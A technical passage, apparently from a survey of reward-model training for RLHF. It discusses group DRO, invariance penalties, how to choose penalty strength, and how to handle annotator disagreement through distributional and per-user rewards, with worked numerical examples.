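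Comparisons need only two groups for length, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Each additional binary shortcut doubles the number of groups, so ten shortcuts would need 1,024, many of them nearly empty.

Looking at such groups separately is useful even without the training method. For example, PRISM's average accuracy on RM-Bench hid its failure on pairs where style favored the incorrect response.

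### Why large models need regularization

In the 60% example, no reward could fit both groups, since they contain the same content with opposite verdicts. Real datasets often have only one verdict per pair, so a large reward model can memorize every verdict. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and group DRO has no high loss to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues encountered this problem with image and language models. Besides the sentence task, they used photographs of birds in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water backgrounds, and celebrity portraits in which hair color correlated with gender. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

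| Training | Birds | Hair color | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When trained to convergence, the models had worst-group accuracies of at least 99% on the training data. Group DRO then made almost no difference on two of the tasks but gained 17 points on birds, a gain the paper overlooks when it describes the result as no improvement. Early stopping prevented the models from fitting everything, so higher accuracy on some groups meant lower accuracy on others. Ordinary training did poorly on the rare groups. Group DRO did better on them and lowered average accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

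A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights worked about as well as early stopping on the images but didn't help the language model. Early stopping therefore looks like the better choice for a reward model, which is a language model with a different output. Developers who train on the preference data for only one pass already do something similar.

Fixed weights are a simpler alternative to group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues gave every group equal total weight and tuned each method separately. Equal weighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on birds, 83.3% on hair color and 64.8% on sentences, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. On the sentences, equal weighting did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group.

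*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO improved models fairly consistently across datasets, though sometimes with drawbacks. On one artificial dataset, the original model misclassified nearly all the minority examples. The model trained with group DRO classified about half of them correctly, but had lower confidence and lower accuracy on the majority.

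### Length after worst-group training

A reward model with a low worst-group loss can still depend on length. Group DRO can leave part of a length bonus in place, or create a length penalty that the annotators never expressed. The table gives the extra reward for the longer response in three cases where the reward can depend only on quality (or completeness) and length.

| How annotators choose | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
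|---|---|---|
| Same content at two lengths, long one 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0 |
| By quality and length, which are unrelated | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| By completeness alone, and complete answers are usually longer | 0 | −0.66 |

In the middle case, annotators choose like the careful ones in the earlier example, so the better response wins 85% of the time when it is longer and 65% when it is shorter. Group DRO brings the loss to 0.55 on both the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs that the shorter one won, but the reward still adds 0.17 for length. The pairs that the longer response won are harder, because the better response won only 71% of them, compared with 81% of the others. A small length bonus lowers the loss on this harder group. The best reward that ignores length has a worst-group loss of 0.60, so group DRO would not select it. Fixed, equal group weights would leave a length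 bonus of 0.15, so group DRO does no better here than simple balancing.

In the last case, annotators choose the more complete answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. The more complete answer is longer in 80% of pairs, so the longer answer wins 65% of the time. Ordinary training correctly gives length no weight, but group DRO subtracts 0.66 from the longer answer's score. Group DRO gives more weight to the pairs that the shorter answer won. In 57% of those pairs, the annotator mistakenly picked the less complete answer, and the model learns from these mistakes to penalize length.

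Both problems arise because group DRO prepares a model for new proportions of the same groups and assumes that each group's contents stay fixed. This assumption is reasonable when a developer requests good and careless answers at different lengths, because the label is then chosen before the text is written. In ordinary comparisons, the text is written first and labeled afterward. If complete answers stopped being longer, the pairs that the shorter response won would contain fewer mistakes, so that group's contents would change along with its size.

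*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) found a similar overcorrection in a real network. The study altered portraits to change a classifier's prediction of blond hair and measured how a separate gender classifier responded. With ordinary training, changes that made a face look blonder to the first classifier also made it look less male to the second. Group DRO improved accuracy, but it replaced this negative relationship with a weaker, slightly positive one.

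### Groups of people

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to people with different preferences. They start from the worst-group loss of a reward model but never train one. Instead they use the formula from direct preference optimization, in which the policy itself implies a reward:

minimize over π the maximum over g of the average in group g of −log σ(β · h),

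h = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

The prompt includes the group's name or description, so the policy can learn different answers for different groups instead of one answer for all of them. The training method determines how much emphasis to put on fitting each group.

Because the worst case can be too pessimistic, they also propose a compromise:

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the group losses) + χ · (highest group loss).

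Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training with chosen group weights, and setting it to 1 gives group DRO. For two groups with equal weights in the average, χ = 0.5 gives the worse-off group 75% of the total weight. The choice of χ is left to future work.

In simulations, two groups differed in size, in the kinds of responses they compared, or in both. The robust method had the lowest worst-group loss in every case. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well when only size differed, but had no effect when the groups were the same size.

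They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model, on surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They used a squared loss instead of the logistic one. Compared with ordinary training on the same loss, robust training improved accuracy on the worst-off country and narrowed the gap in losses between countries.

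Training increased the weight of the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. Giving smaller groups more weight would then have reduced Japan's weight when it should have increased. The experiment shows that the method can balance groups when the labels are clean. It takes each country's most popular answer as the winner, which hides disagreement within the country and so removes the noise that causes problems for group DRO.

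Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method GRPO, which usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. In that algorithm, a "group" is a set of responses the policy generates for the same prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the others'. The algorithm doesn't involve groups of people or worst-case losses.

### Adding shifts in labels and prompts

Group DRO assumes that nothing changes within a group. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, relax this assumption for direct preference optimization by guarding against changes in the labels, the prompts and the group proportions at once.

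For labels, they suppose that an adversary may flip a share ρ of the verdicts. Flipping a verdict with margin m changes its loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), a difference of m. The worst-case loss is therefore −log σ(m) + ρ · m when the margin is positive. Direct preference optimization can keep lowering its loss on a pair by raising the margin, but with the extra term the loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05.

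For prompts, the method shifts the network's numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, within a limit. For groups, it gives more weight to those with high losses but keeps the weights within a set distance of the original proportions. With six equal groups and a distance of 0.2, the worst group's weight can rise from 17% to at most 37%.

Jian and Yang tested the method on text that expresses emotions, using learned rewards to determine the preferences. They sorted the examples into six groups by clustering the examples' representations. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

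| Training | No shift | New group proportions | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 77.8% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Group protection only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| Label protection only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 76.1% |
| Prompt protection only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Full TPO | 85.1% | 81.7% | 79.9% |

Most of the gain came from the prompt protection. Jian and Yang describe the group protection as including Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case. It barely helped even when the group proportions changed, and with a small Llama model it made no difference under that change (83.4% with or without it). This may be because clusters of similar texts don't necessarily differ in what people prefer or in how hard they are to learn. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

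The full method resisted random label flips less well than a method designed for them. It did best when an adversary flipped many of the clearest preferences, where its limit on margins should help. On general benchmarks, it improved instruction following from 75.4% to as much as 79.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model, and changed the other scores by less than 1.5 points.

### Worst-group training with explicit rewards

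Published work that minimizes the worst-group loss of a separate reward model is hard to find. Ramesh and colleagues state that objective only as a step towards their own. They also mention a 2022 Anthropic reward model that weighted the losses on helpfulness and harmlessness data, but with a fixed parameter. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses a worst-case objective, but over parts of a single response.

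The best-known method with explicit rewards focuses on the worst-off group later, when training the policy. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train one reward model per group of users. To infer the groups, they assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrain each model on its own users, and repeat. During policy training, they repeatedly find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

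In experiments where GPT-4 played the annotators, a single reward model was inaccurate for minority groups. When two groups had equal numbers of users, its accuracy was 66.8% for the first and 70.4% for the second. When the first group had ten times as many users as the second, its accuracy was 71.6% for the first and 42.0% for the second. A procedure that instead trained a separate reward model for each of two equal groups had sorted all the users correctly after four rounds.

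On the same kind of data, the final policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's preferences and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained on a single reward from the 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively. But the method seems to have used data from evenly split users, so a fairer baseline is the single reward trained on evenly split data, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

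The method can also pick the wrong group as worst off. The published algorithm compares the reward models' average scores directly, but each model's scores include an arbitrary constant. Adding 5 to every score from one model could make the other group look worst off throughout training. Subtracting the starting policy's average from each would remove the constants, but the reward models could still differ in scale. Group DRO avoids the constants by comparing losses. *MPO* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable.

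Other researchers have changed how explicit reward models treat groups without minimizing the worst-off group's loss. Such methods seem needed, because *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences between demographic groups in every reward model it tested. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains the gaps between such groups, for example in the average probability that the reward model assigns to the chosen response. As with V-REx, training can close a gap by lowering the better-served group's result.

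Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, look for changes that help one group without hurting another. They train a specialist reward model for each group, then train a single model to reproduce the margin that the relevant specialist gives each pair. On a dataset of preferred answer styles, the single model's accuracy was 74.5% for minority styles and 78.7% for majority ones. They criticize simple reweighting for helping minorities at the majority's expense. The results on this dataset support that criticism, since reweighting reached 72.7% and 76.4%, while another method that adapts to the user reached 69.7% and 78.4%. On their other dataset, though, reweighting beat that method for both groups, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

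### Which group gets the weight

Group DRO gives weight to the group with the highest loss, whatever the cause. Suppose annotators in one source choose the better response 75% of the time, and annotators in another source of equal size choose at random. The loss on the random labels reaches its minimum, 0.69, only when all margins are zero. If a reward model gives every better response the same margin, ordinary training sets that margin to 0.51. Group DRO puts all the weight on the random source and sets the margin to 0. Ramesh and colleagues' compromise with χ = 0.5 would set it to 0.25.

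Less extreme noise has a similar effect. Training would put all the weight on the hurried annotators, who choose the better response 60% of the time, and none on the careful ones. The reward would also favor length as much as the hurried annotators do. Correcting for this requires an estimate of each group's noise, as with V-REx.

Small groups can get extra weight by chance. Suppose 20 annotators each judge 50 pairs, all choosing the better response 75% of the time, and the reward model has learned the correct margin of 1.10. The true loss is 0.56 for everyone, but the highest of the 20 measured losses will typically be about 0.69. Group DRO would then give that annotator extra weight because of sampling noise.

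A network can also memorize a small group, which makes the group's training loss misleadingly low. In the bird photographs, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Even with strong regularization, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, small groups did better at the expense of large ones. The correction makes sense if small groups have high test losses because the network has memorized them, but for the 20 annotators it would only add the same amount to each one's loss.

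All of this assumes that the developer knows which group each example belongs to. Length is easy to compute, but datasets often don't record who made each choice. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, need no such records because they group mathematics problems by how often the policy currently solves them. They then give more weight to groups with high average loss. Using the average keeps common groups from dominating merely because their total loss is higher. Compared with Group Relative Policy Optimization, this raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13%.

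A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a low success rate usually means that the problem is hard for the model. A high loss on a preference pair may instead mean that the label is wrong. If 5% of the labels in a dataset are reversed and a reward model ranks most other pairs correctly, grouping pairs by their loss will put many of the reversed labels in one group, and group DRO will train the reward model to reproduce them.

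## Choosing the strength of the penalty

Most of the methods so far include a number that the developer has to choose, such as λ in the kernel penalties and in IRMv1. Developers usually train several models with different values and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. For a penalty on a shortcut, this tends to favor too small a value, because the shortcut also predicts the held-out labels.

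The table covers the example of the annotators who choose the long version of an answer 60% of the time. In this example, the developer sorts responses into two length bins and penalizes the MMD between the bins' rewards. Apart from the length bonus, rewards have a standard deviation of 1. For each λ, the table gives the length bonus that minimizes the training objective. The last column gives the factor by which reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the long version.

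| λ | Length bonus | Held-out loss | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.673 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.680 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.691 | 1.3 |

Held-out loss is lowest with no penalty. Accuracy doesn't help choose λ either, because any positive length bonus gives the longer version the higher reward every time, which is right for 60% of pairs. On comparisons from annotators who ignore length, the loss would be higher at λ = 0 (0.714) than at λ = 10 (0.693). But a developer with enough of those comparisons could just train on them.

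### An older version of the problem

Researchers in domain generalization, who study how models perform on data from sources absent from training, faced this problem earlier. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 20 random settings and picked the best in three ways. The table shows test accuracy on handwritten digits with misleading colors.

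| Data used to pick the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM was the best of the nine algorithms on this task when settings were chosen using data from the test source, but it was no better than ordinary training when they were chosen using ordinary held-out data. Averaged over all seven datasets, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point under any of the three selection methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers who tune on test data should say so.

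*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported the same difficulty. Models with high validation accuracy often did poorly on test data, which the paper attributes to the spurious correlation in the validation set.

### Holding out sources and groups

Testing on a left-out source assumes that new data will differ from the existing sources about as much as they differ from one another. Suppose annotators see the same content at two lengths, and choose the long version 80% of the time in one source and 55% in another. A model trained on the first source learns a length bonus of 1.39, which raises the loss on the second from 0.69 with no bonus to 0.85. A model trained on the second learns a bonus of 0.20, which is too small for the first source but still lowers the loss there. If a penalty shrinks both bonuses by the same factor, the average loss on the left-out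 source is lowest when about a quarter of each bonus remains. If annotators chose the long version 60% of the time in both sources, the loss would be lowest with no penalty.

A developer with only one source of data can split the held-out pairs by whether the longer or the shorter response won, and pick the λ with the lowest loss on the worse group. This method needs no data from a shifted distribution, but like group DRO, it can select a reward that penalizes length when annotators care only about completeness.

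With many small groups, such as individual annotators, the worst group's result is also noisy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, propose a softer measure. They sort the groups from worst to best and add up their losses, weighting the i-th group's loss by 1/log₂(i + 1), so the first four groups get weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43.

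To test it, they trained 16 models to predict star ratings from reviews, treating each reviewer as a group. They ranked the models by each measure on one set of reviewers, then compared each ranking with the ranking by worst-reviewer accuracy on another set. On Amazon reviews, the cosine similarity between the two rankings was 0.85 for the best soft measure, 0.74 for average accuracy and 0.72 for worst-reviewer accuracy. Two random rankings of 16 models would have a similarity of about 0.77, so choosing by the worst reviewer was no better than chance. On the other two datasets, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.95 for every measure. More than a third of the models also tied on worst-reviewer accuracy, as might be expected when a reviewer has only a few dozen reviews.

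The validation reviewers in these tests weren't in the training set, and for two of the datasets the researchers deliberately picked reviewers who wrote differently from the training reviewers. The soft measure therefore makes better use of shifted data but doesn't replace it.

### Reweighting the held-out data

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, simulate the missing data by giving each held-out example the weight

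P(label) · P(Z) / P(label, Z),

where Z is the spurious variable. Suppose again that a flattering phrase appears in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. Chosen responses with the phrase and rejected ones without it get a weight of 0.625, and the rarer combinations get 2.5. In the weighted data the phrase no longer predicts the label, so a model gains nothing by relying on it.

The weights also correct the unconditional MMD penalty, which would otherwise penalize even a perfect reward model on this data. After weighting, that model's rewards have the same distribution with and without the phrase, so the MMD is zero. Makar and colleagues prove more generally, for linear models, that if the label and the spurious variable are correlated, the best invariant predictor has an unweighted MMD above zero. A penalty strong enough to push the MMD below that value rules that predictor out.

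Reweighting reduces precision. With the 80/20 split, 1,000 weighted responses give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones, and with a 95/5 split, only about as much as 190. Reweighting also assumes that the label came first and that neither variable affects the other, although the method extends to other cases where the correlation is purely spurious. If annotators choose by completeness and complete answers tend to be longer, the weighted loss is lowest for a reward that subtracts 0.62 for length, which is almost the same mistake as with worst-group validation.

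### Independence first, accuracy second

To choose λ, Makar and colleagues first compute the weighted MMD on each of five validation folds and use a t-test to discard every model whose average MMD differs significantly from zero. They then pick the best-performing model from those that remain. They measure the MMD on validation data because a network can overfit the penalty, which makes the MMD on the training data misleadingly small.

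They tried this on chest X-rays, using training data in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it.

| Training | Same correlation with sex | Correlation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights, MMD penalty and two-step choice | 0.85 | 0.75 |
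| MMD penalty and two-step choice, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have dropped the penalty and lost 0.06 once the correlation disappeared. In a separate experiment with bird photographs, most of the improvement came from the weights used in training, and the two-step choice made the models somewhat more robust than ordinary validation did.

The t-test is a poor way to decide which models pass, though. Suppose the five folds give an MMD² of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.10. The average of 0.05 is higher than the 0.03 that a length bonus of 0.41 produces, but the values vary so much that the p-value is just above 0.05 and the model passes. A model with values between 0.009 and 0.011 in every fold fails, even though it is much closer to independence. It would be better to set a limit in advance and require the MMD to be below it with high confidence.

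### A penalty of nearly zero

A low penalty during training is weak evidence of invariance. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) trained IRMv1 on colored digits with two environments, then reversed the link between color and label for the test. Test accuracy was 66.9% with 25,000 images per environment and 58.5% with 12,500, yet the IRMv1 penalty ended close to zero in both cases. Accuracy on data like the first training environment rose from 71.4% to 73.2% with fewer images. A developer who looked only at the penalty and this accuracy would have thought the model trained on less data was slightly better.

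IRMv1 did much worse with a second shortcut, a small patch in a corner of the image. It scored 93.5% on data like the first environment but 13.4% when both shortcuts were reversed.

Bae and colleagues propose a different training method, which adjusts a copy of the network to one environment and evaluates it on the others. Its test accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 68.3% when they halved the data. Because a shortcut can lower validation loss, they stop training when the environments' validation losses are close enough. That rule would work poorly on preference data if the environments were careful and hurried annotators, because their losses should differ even under a perfect reward model.

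### Coefficients in published reward models

Wang and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0 to 10 for flattery and five from 0.1 to 100 for length, but they give no rule for choosing among them. Their finding that higher values moved shorter responses up the ranking doesn't show how high λ should be.

For the concept experiment they list the values they settled on.

| Dataset | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
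|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| IMDB | 0.3 | 3 |
| Amazon shoes | 0.1 | 1 |

The conditional version has its largest coefficient on IMDB, the only dataset where it lowered accuracy. The penalty seems too strong there, but the datasets differ in other ways, and only a sweep of the coefficient on IMDB could confirm this.

A λ that works well in one setup may be much too strong or too weak in another. The penalty in Wang and colleagues' formula is a sum over pairs of bins. Ten bins make 45 pairs and 30 bins make 435, so with the same λ the penalty can be nearly ten times as strong with 30 bins. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs would fix this.

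Ye and colleagues used a fixed schedule for PRISM's two coefficients instead of tuning them. Both rise steadily from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training and then fall to 0.06 by the end. This takes little compute and avoids tuning on test data, but the schedule doesn't adjust to how biased the labels are. Without results for other schedules, it is hard to know whether PRISM would have done better with a stronger penalty.

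### What too strong a penalty does

Suppose annotators choose the more complete answer 75% of the time and ignore length, and the more complete answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The correct reward adds 1.10 for completeness and nothing for length. Suppose a penalty then forces the longer and shorter answers to each prompt to have the same average reward. The best reward under that constraint adds 1.24 for completeness and subtracts 0.74 for length. When the more complete answer is longer, its advantage therefore falls from 1.10 to 0.50. The constrained reward still ranks the more complete answer first in every pair, so held-out accuracy stays at 75%.

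A within-prompt MMD penalty is stricter, because it requires the whole distributions to match. In this example, they match only if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward. As λ grows, the penalty first removes some of the credit for completeness and eventually removes all differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

### Testing candidates on edited responses

The developer can check λ more directly by scoring edited responses. The penalty is too weak if adding filler raises the reward, and probably too strong if removing a necessary step no longer lowers it. Both tests assume that the edits change little else, or that the developer can cancel the side effects, as RATE does by rewriting twice.

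The effect of filler on the reward means little unless it is compared with another effect, such as that of a deliberate factual error. A penalty that halves every reward also halves the filler effect, but it leaves all the rankings the same, and a developer can undo it by halving β. Such a penalty also halves the effect of the error, so the ratio of the two effects doesn't change.

A developer could combine these ideas as follows:

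1. Choose β and the largest acceptable filler bonus before training. A bonus of b multiplies the odds of the padded version by exp(b/β), so accepting a doubling at β = 0.1 allows a bonus of 0.07.
2. Set aside some human comparisons, and edit several hundred held-out responses. Make one version with added filler, one without a necessary step, and one with a factual error at the same length.
3. Train models with λ = 0 and with a series of values, each about three times the last.
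4. Rescale each model's rewards so that the factual error costs the same in all of them as it does at λ = 0. Discard any model whose filler bonus might exceed the limit for some type of prompt, allowing for sampling error. If the bonus varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 400 edits give the average to within about 0.05.
5. Discard any model that barely reacts to the missing step. Of the rest, keep the one with the lowest loss on the human comparisons. Held-out loss still favors a weak penalty, but by now every candidate has met the limit on filler.
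6. Train a policy on the chosen reward model, and ask people to compare its answers with those of a policy trained at λ = 0. If the new policy writes longer answers than any in the edited set, repeat the test at those lengths.

If no model passes both tests, the penalty probably can't separate filler from useful detail in this data, and the developer needs different comparisons or another method.

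This procedure can't find a shortcut that nobody thought to edit, so a model that passes the length test may still reward headings or a confident tone. It can also miss a length effect that raises some rewards and lowers others within the same type of prompt. If the language model that writes the filler also makes the prose a little worse, a real length bonus may look like zero. And if the human comparisons come from annotators who mistake confidence for accuracy, the fifth step will favor reward models that also reward confidence as if it were accuracy.

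## Annotator disagreement: noise to remove or preference to represent

Held-out human comparisons can show which reward model is best only if the annotators want roughly the same things, and often they don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. A developer can treat this disagreement as noise to remove or as a record of what different people want.

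### Keeping only what every annotator rewards

Annotator invariance is the strictest way to remove it. The reward may use only features that predict preference alike for every annotator. If φ stands for those features of a pair of responses, then for any two annotators a and b,

P(a chooses the first response | φ) = P(b chooses the first response | φ).

This is the condition behind IRM, with each annotator as an environment.

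Suppose all annotators value accuracy equally, but some are also swayed by a confident tone. Tone then predicts only some annotators' choices, so requiring invariance across annotators removes tone and keeps accuracy, without the developer having to list everyone's biases beforehand. The finished model will also mostly serve people who never labeled anything, and they gain nothing from a reward that has learned one annotator's fondness for bullet points and another's fatigue late in a shift.

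Careless annotators are a problem here, as they were for IRM. If even one annotator in a hundred ignores accuracy, exact invariance drops it.

A milder version of the noise view gives each annotator a reliability that multiplies the margin, like the separate scales for careful and hurried sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this reduces the differences between annotators to one number per annotator, which stays the same in every context. That number can account for carelessness, but not for legitimate differences in taste, such as when one person wants two lines and another wants the full derivation.

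### A 60/40 split over concision

Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the more concise of two equally good answers, and 40% always prefer the more detailed one. Training on the pooled labels gives concise answers a reward margin of 0.41, because they win 60% of comparisons. Annotator invariance removes concision from the reward, because concision predicts opposite choices in the two groups. Worst-group training also gives a margin of zero, since a bonus for either style raises the loss of the group that dislikes it. User-specific rewards give concise answers a positive margin for annotators in the first group and a negative margin for those in the second.

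The table shows how often each group would get its preferred style after reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1, starting from a model that writes both styles equally often.

| Reward | Margin for the concise answer | Concise group | Detailed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.41 | 98% | 2% |
| Annotator-invariant | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-group | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| User-specific | Positive or negative, by user | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

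On average, the pooled reward gives 60% of people the style they want, compared with 50% for the invariant reward. The invariant reward treats the two groups equally here only because it leaves the style to chance.

The reliability model does no better. If reliability can't be negative, the best fit treats concision as quality and the other 40% of annotators as choosing at random, even though they chose the detailed answer every time.

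In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for rewards that fit the individual, using an example in which people split in the same proportions between direct and carefully qualified answers. The harm from following the majority grows with the number of traits on which people differ. If people split 60/40 independently on three traits, for example length, formality and tone, a policy that always followed the majority would suit only 22% of them on all three.

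### What pooled training computes

With more than two candidate answers, pooled training doesn't even follow the majority reliably. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of candidates is equally common.

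Suppose there is a third answer that is detailed but rambling. Everyone prefers the good detailed answer to the rambling one, and the 60% still prefer the concise answer to both.

| Answer | Against concise | Against detailed | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled reward now ranks the detailed answer first, although 60% of annotators prefer the concise one. The ranking changed only because the developer showed a different set of answers. Annotators can also manipulate the ranking. If half of the concise group falsely claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 55% and the concise one would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known for rewarding such misreporting.

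Comparisons also don't show how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so training on all users' comparisons together teaches the chatbot to mention it less, although the information matters a great deal to the few who need it.

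The best theoretical support for treating disagreement as noise is that pooled training ranks responses by average benefit if the disagreement about each response has the same distribution and is independent between responses. Random mistakes may well meet these conditions, but opposed tastes violate independence, because the people who like the concise answer more are the same people who like the detailed one less.

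### Rewards with a spread

Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In its simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. When an annotator chooses response a over response b, the loss is

−log F[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)],

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

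Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF without labels showing which comparisons were about helpfulness and which about harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in reward the text explained. With the simpler version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the model had detected the conflict between the two objectives.

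They then used the spread to make the reward more cautious, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed levels did so 32.1% of the time when responses were scored by their average and 13.4% when they were scored by the bottom 1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

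Caution makes sense when one group of annotators has spotted a danger, but in matters of taste it favors the answer that nobody minds. If some annotators want a concise answer and others want a detailed one, a medium-length answer that everyone finds acceptable would beat both, even though nobody wanted it.

The spread is also hard to determine. In the 60/40 example, the loss requires only that the fraction inside F equal 0.25, so a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits as well as a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two extra labels per response fix the scale. One label records whether the response's quality is above a low bar, and the other records whether it is above a high bar. If 60% of people put an answer above a low bar of 0 and 40% put it above a high bar of 1, its mean must be 0.5 and its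 standard deviation about 2. In the experiments, though, each response's labels came from a single score by another reward model or a judge, so they contain no information about how people differ. That information has to come from the split votes in the comparisons.

The original method did poorly on real disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it ranked 53.3% of MultiPref judgments correctly, against 66.3% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. They revised the loss to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to account for people judging similar responses similarly, which raised accuracy to 66.4%. They also measured how often each model rated a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed. The revised model did so 61.5% of the time, while standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A standard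 reward model's margin is therefore almost useless for detecting disagreement, and better methods still make many errors.

### Rewards for each user

A distribution can show that people disagree about an answer, but not which people want it. To predict that, the reward model needs information about the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) proposes a network that takes several of one person's comparisons and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. The reward then depends on the prompt, the response and z. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a simpler structure, in which all users share a few base rewards and each user has their own weights on them. In the example, concision would be one base reward, with a positive weight for some users and a negative weight for others.

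A few comparisons can be enough to identify which style a user prefers. Suppose users choose their preferred style 75% of the time, and a new user picks the detailed answer in four comparisons out of five. Each detailed choice multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the detailed group by 3, and the other choice divides them by 3, so the probability rises from 40% to 95%. If the developer assigns every user to the likelier group after five comparisons, about 90% of each group gets the right style.

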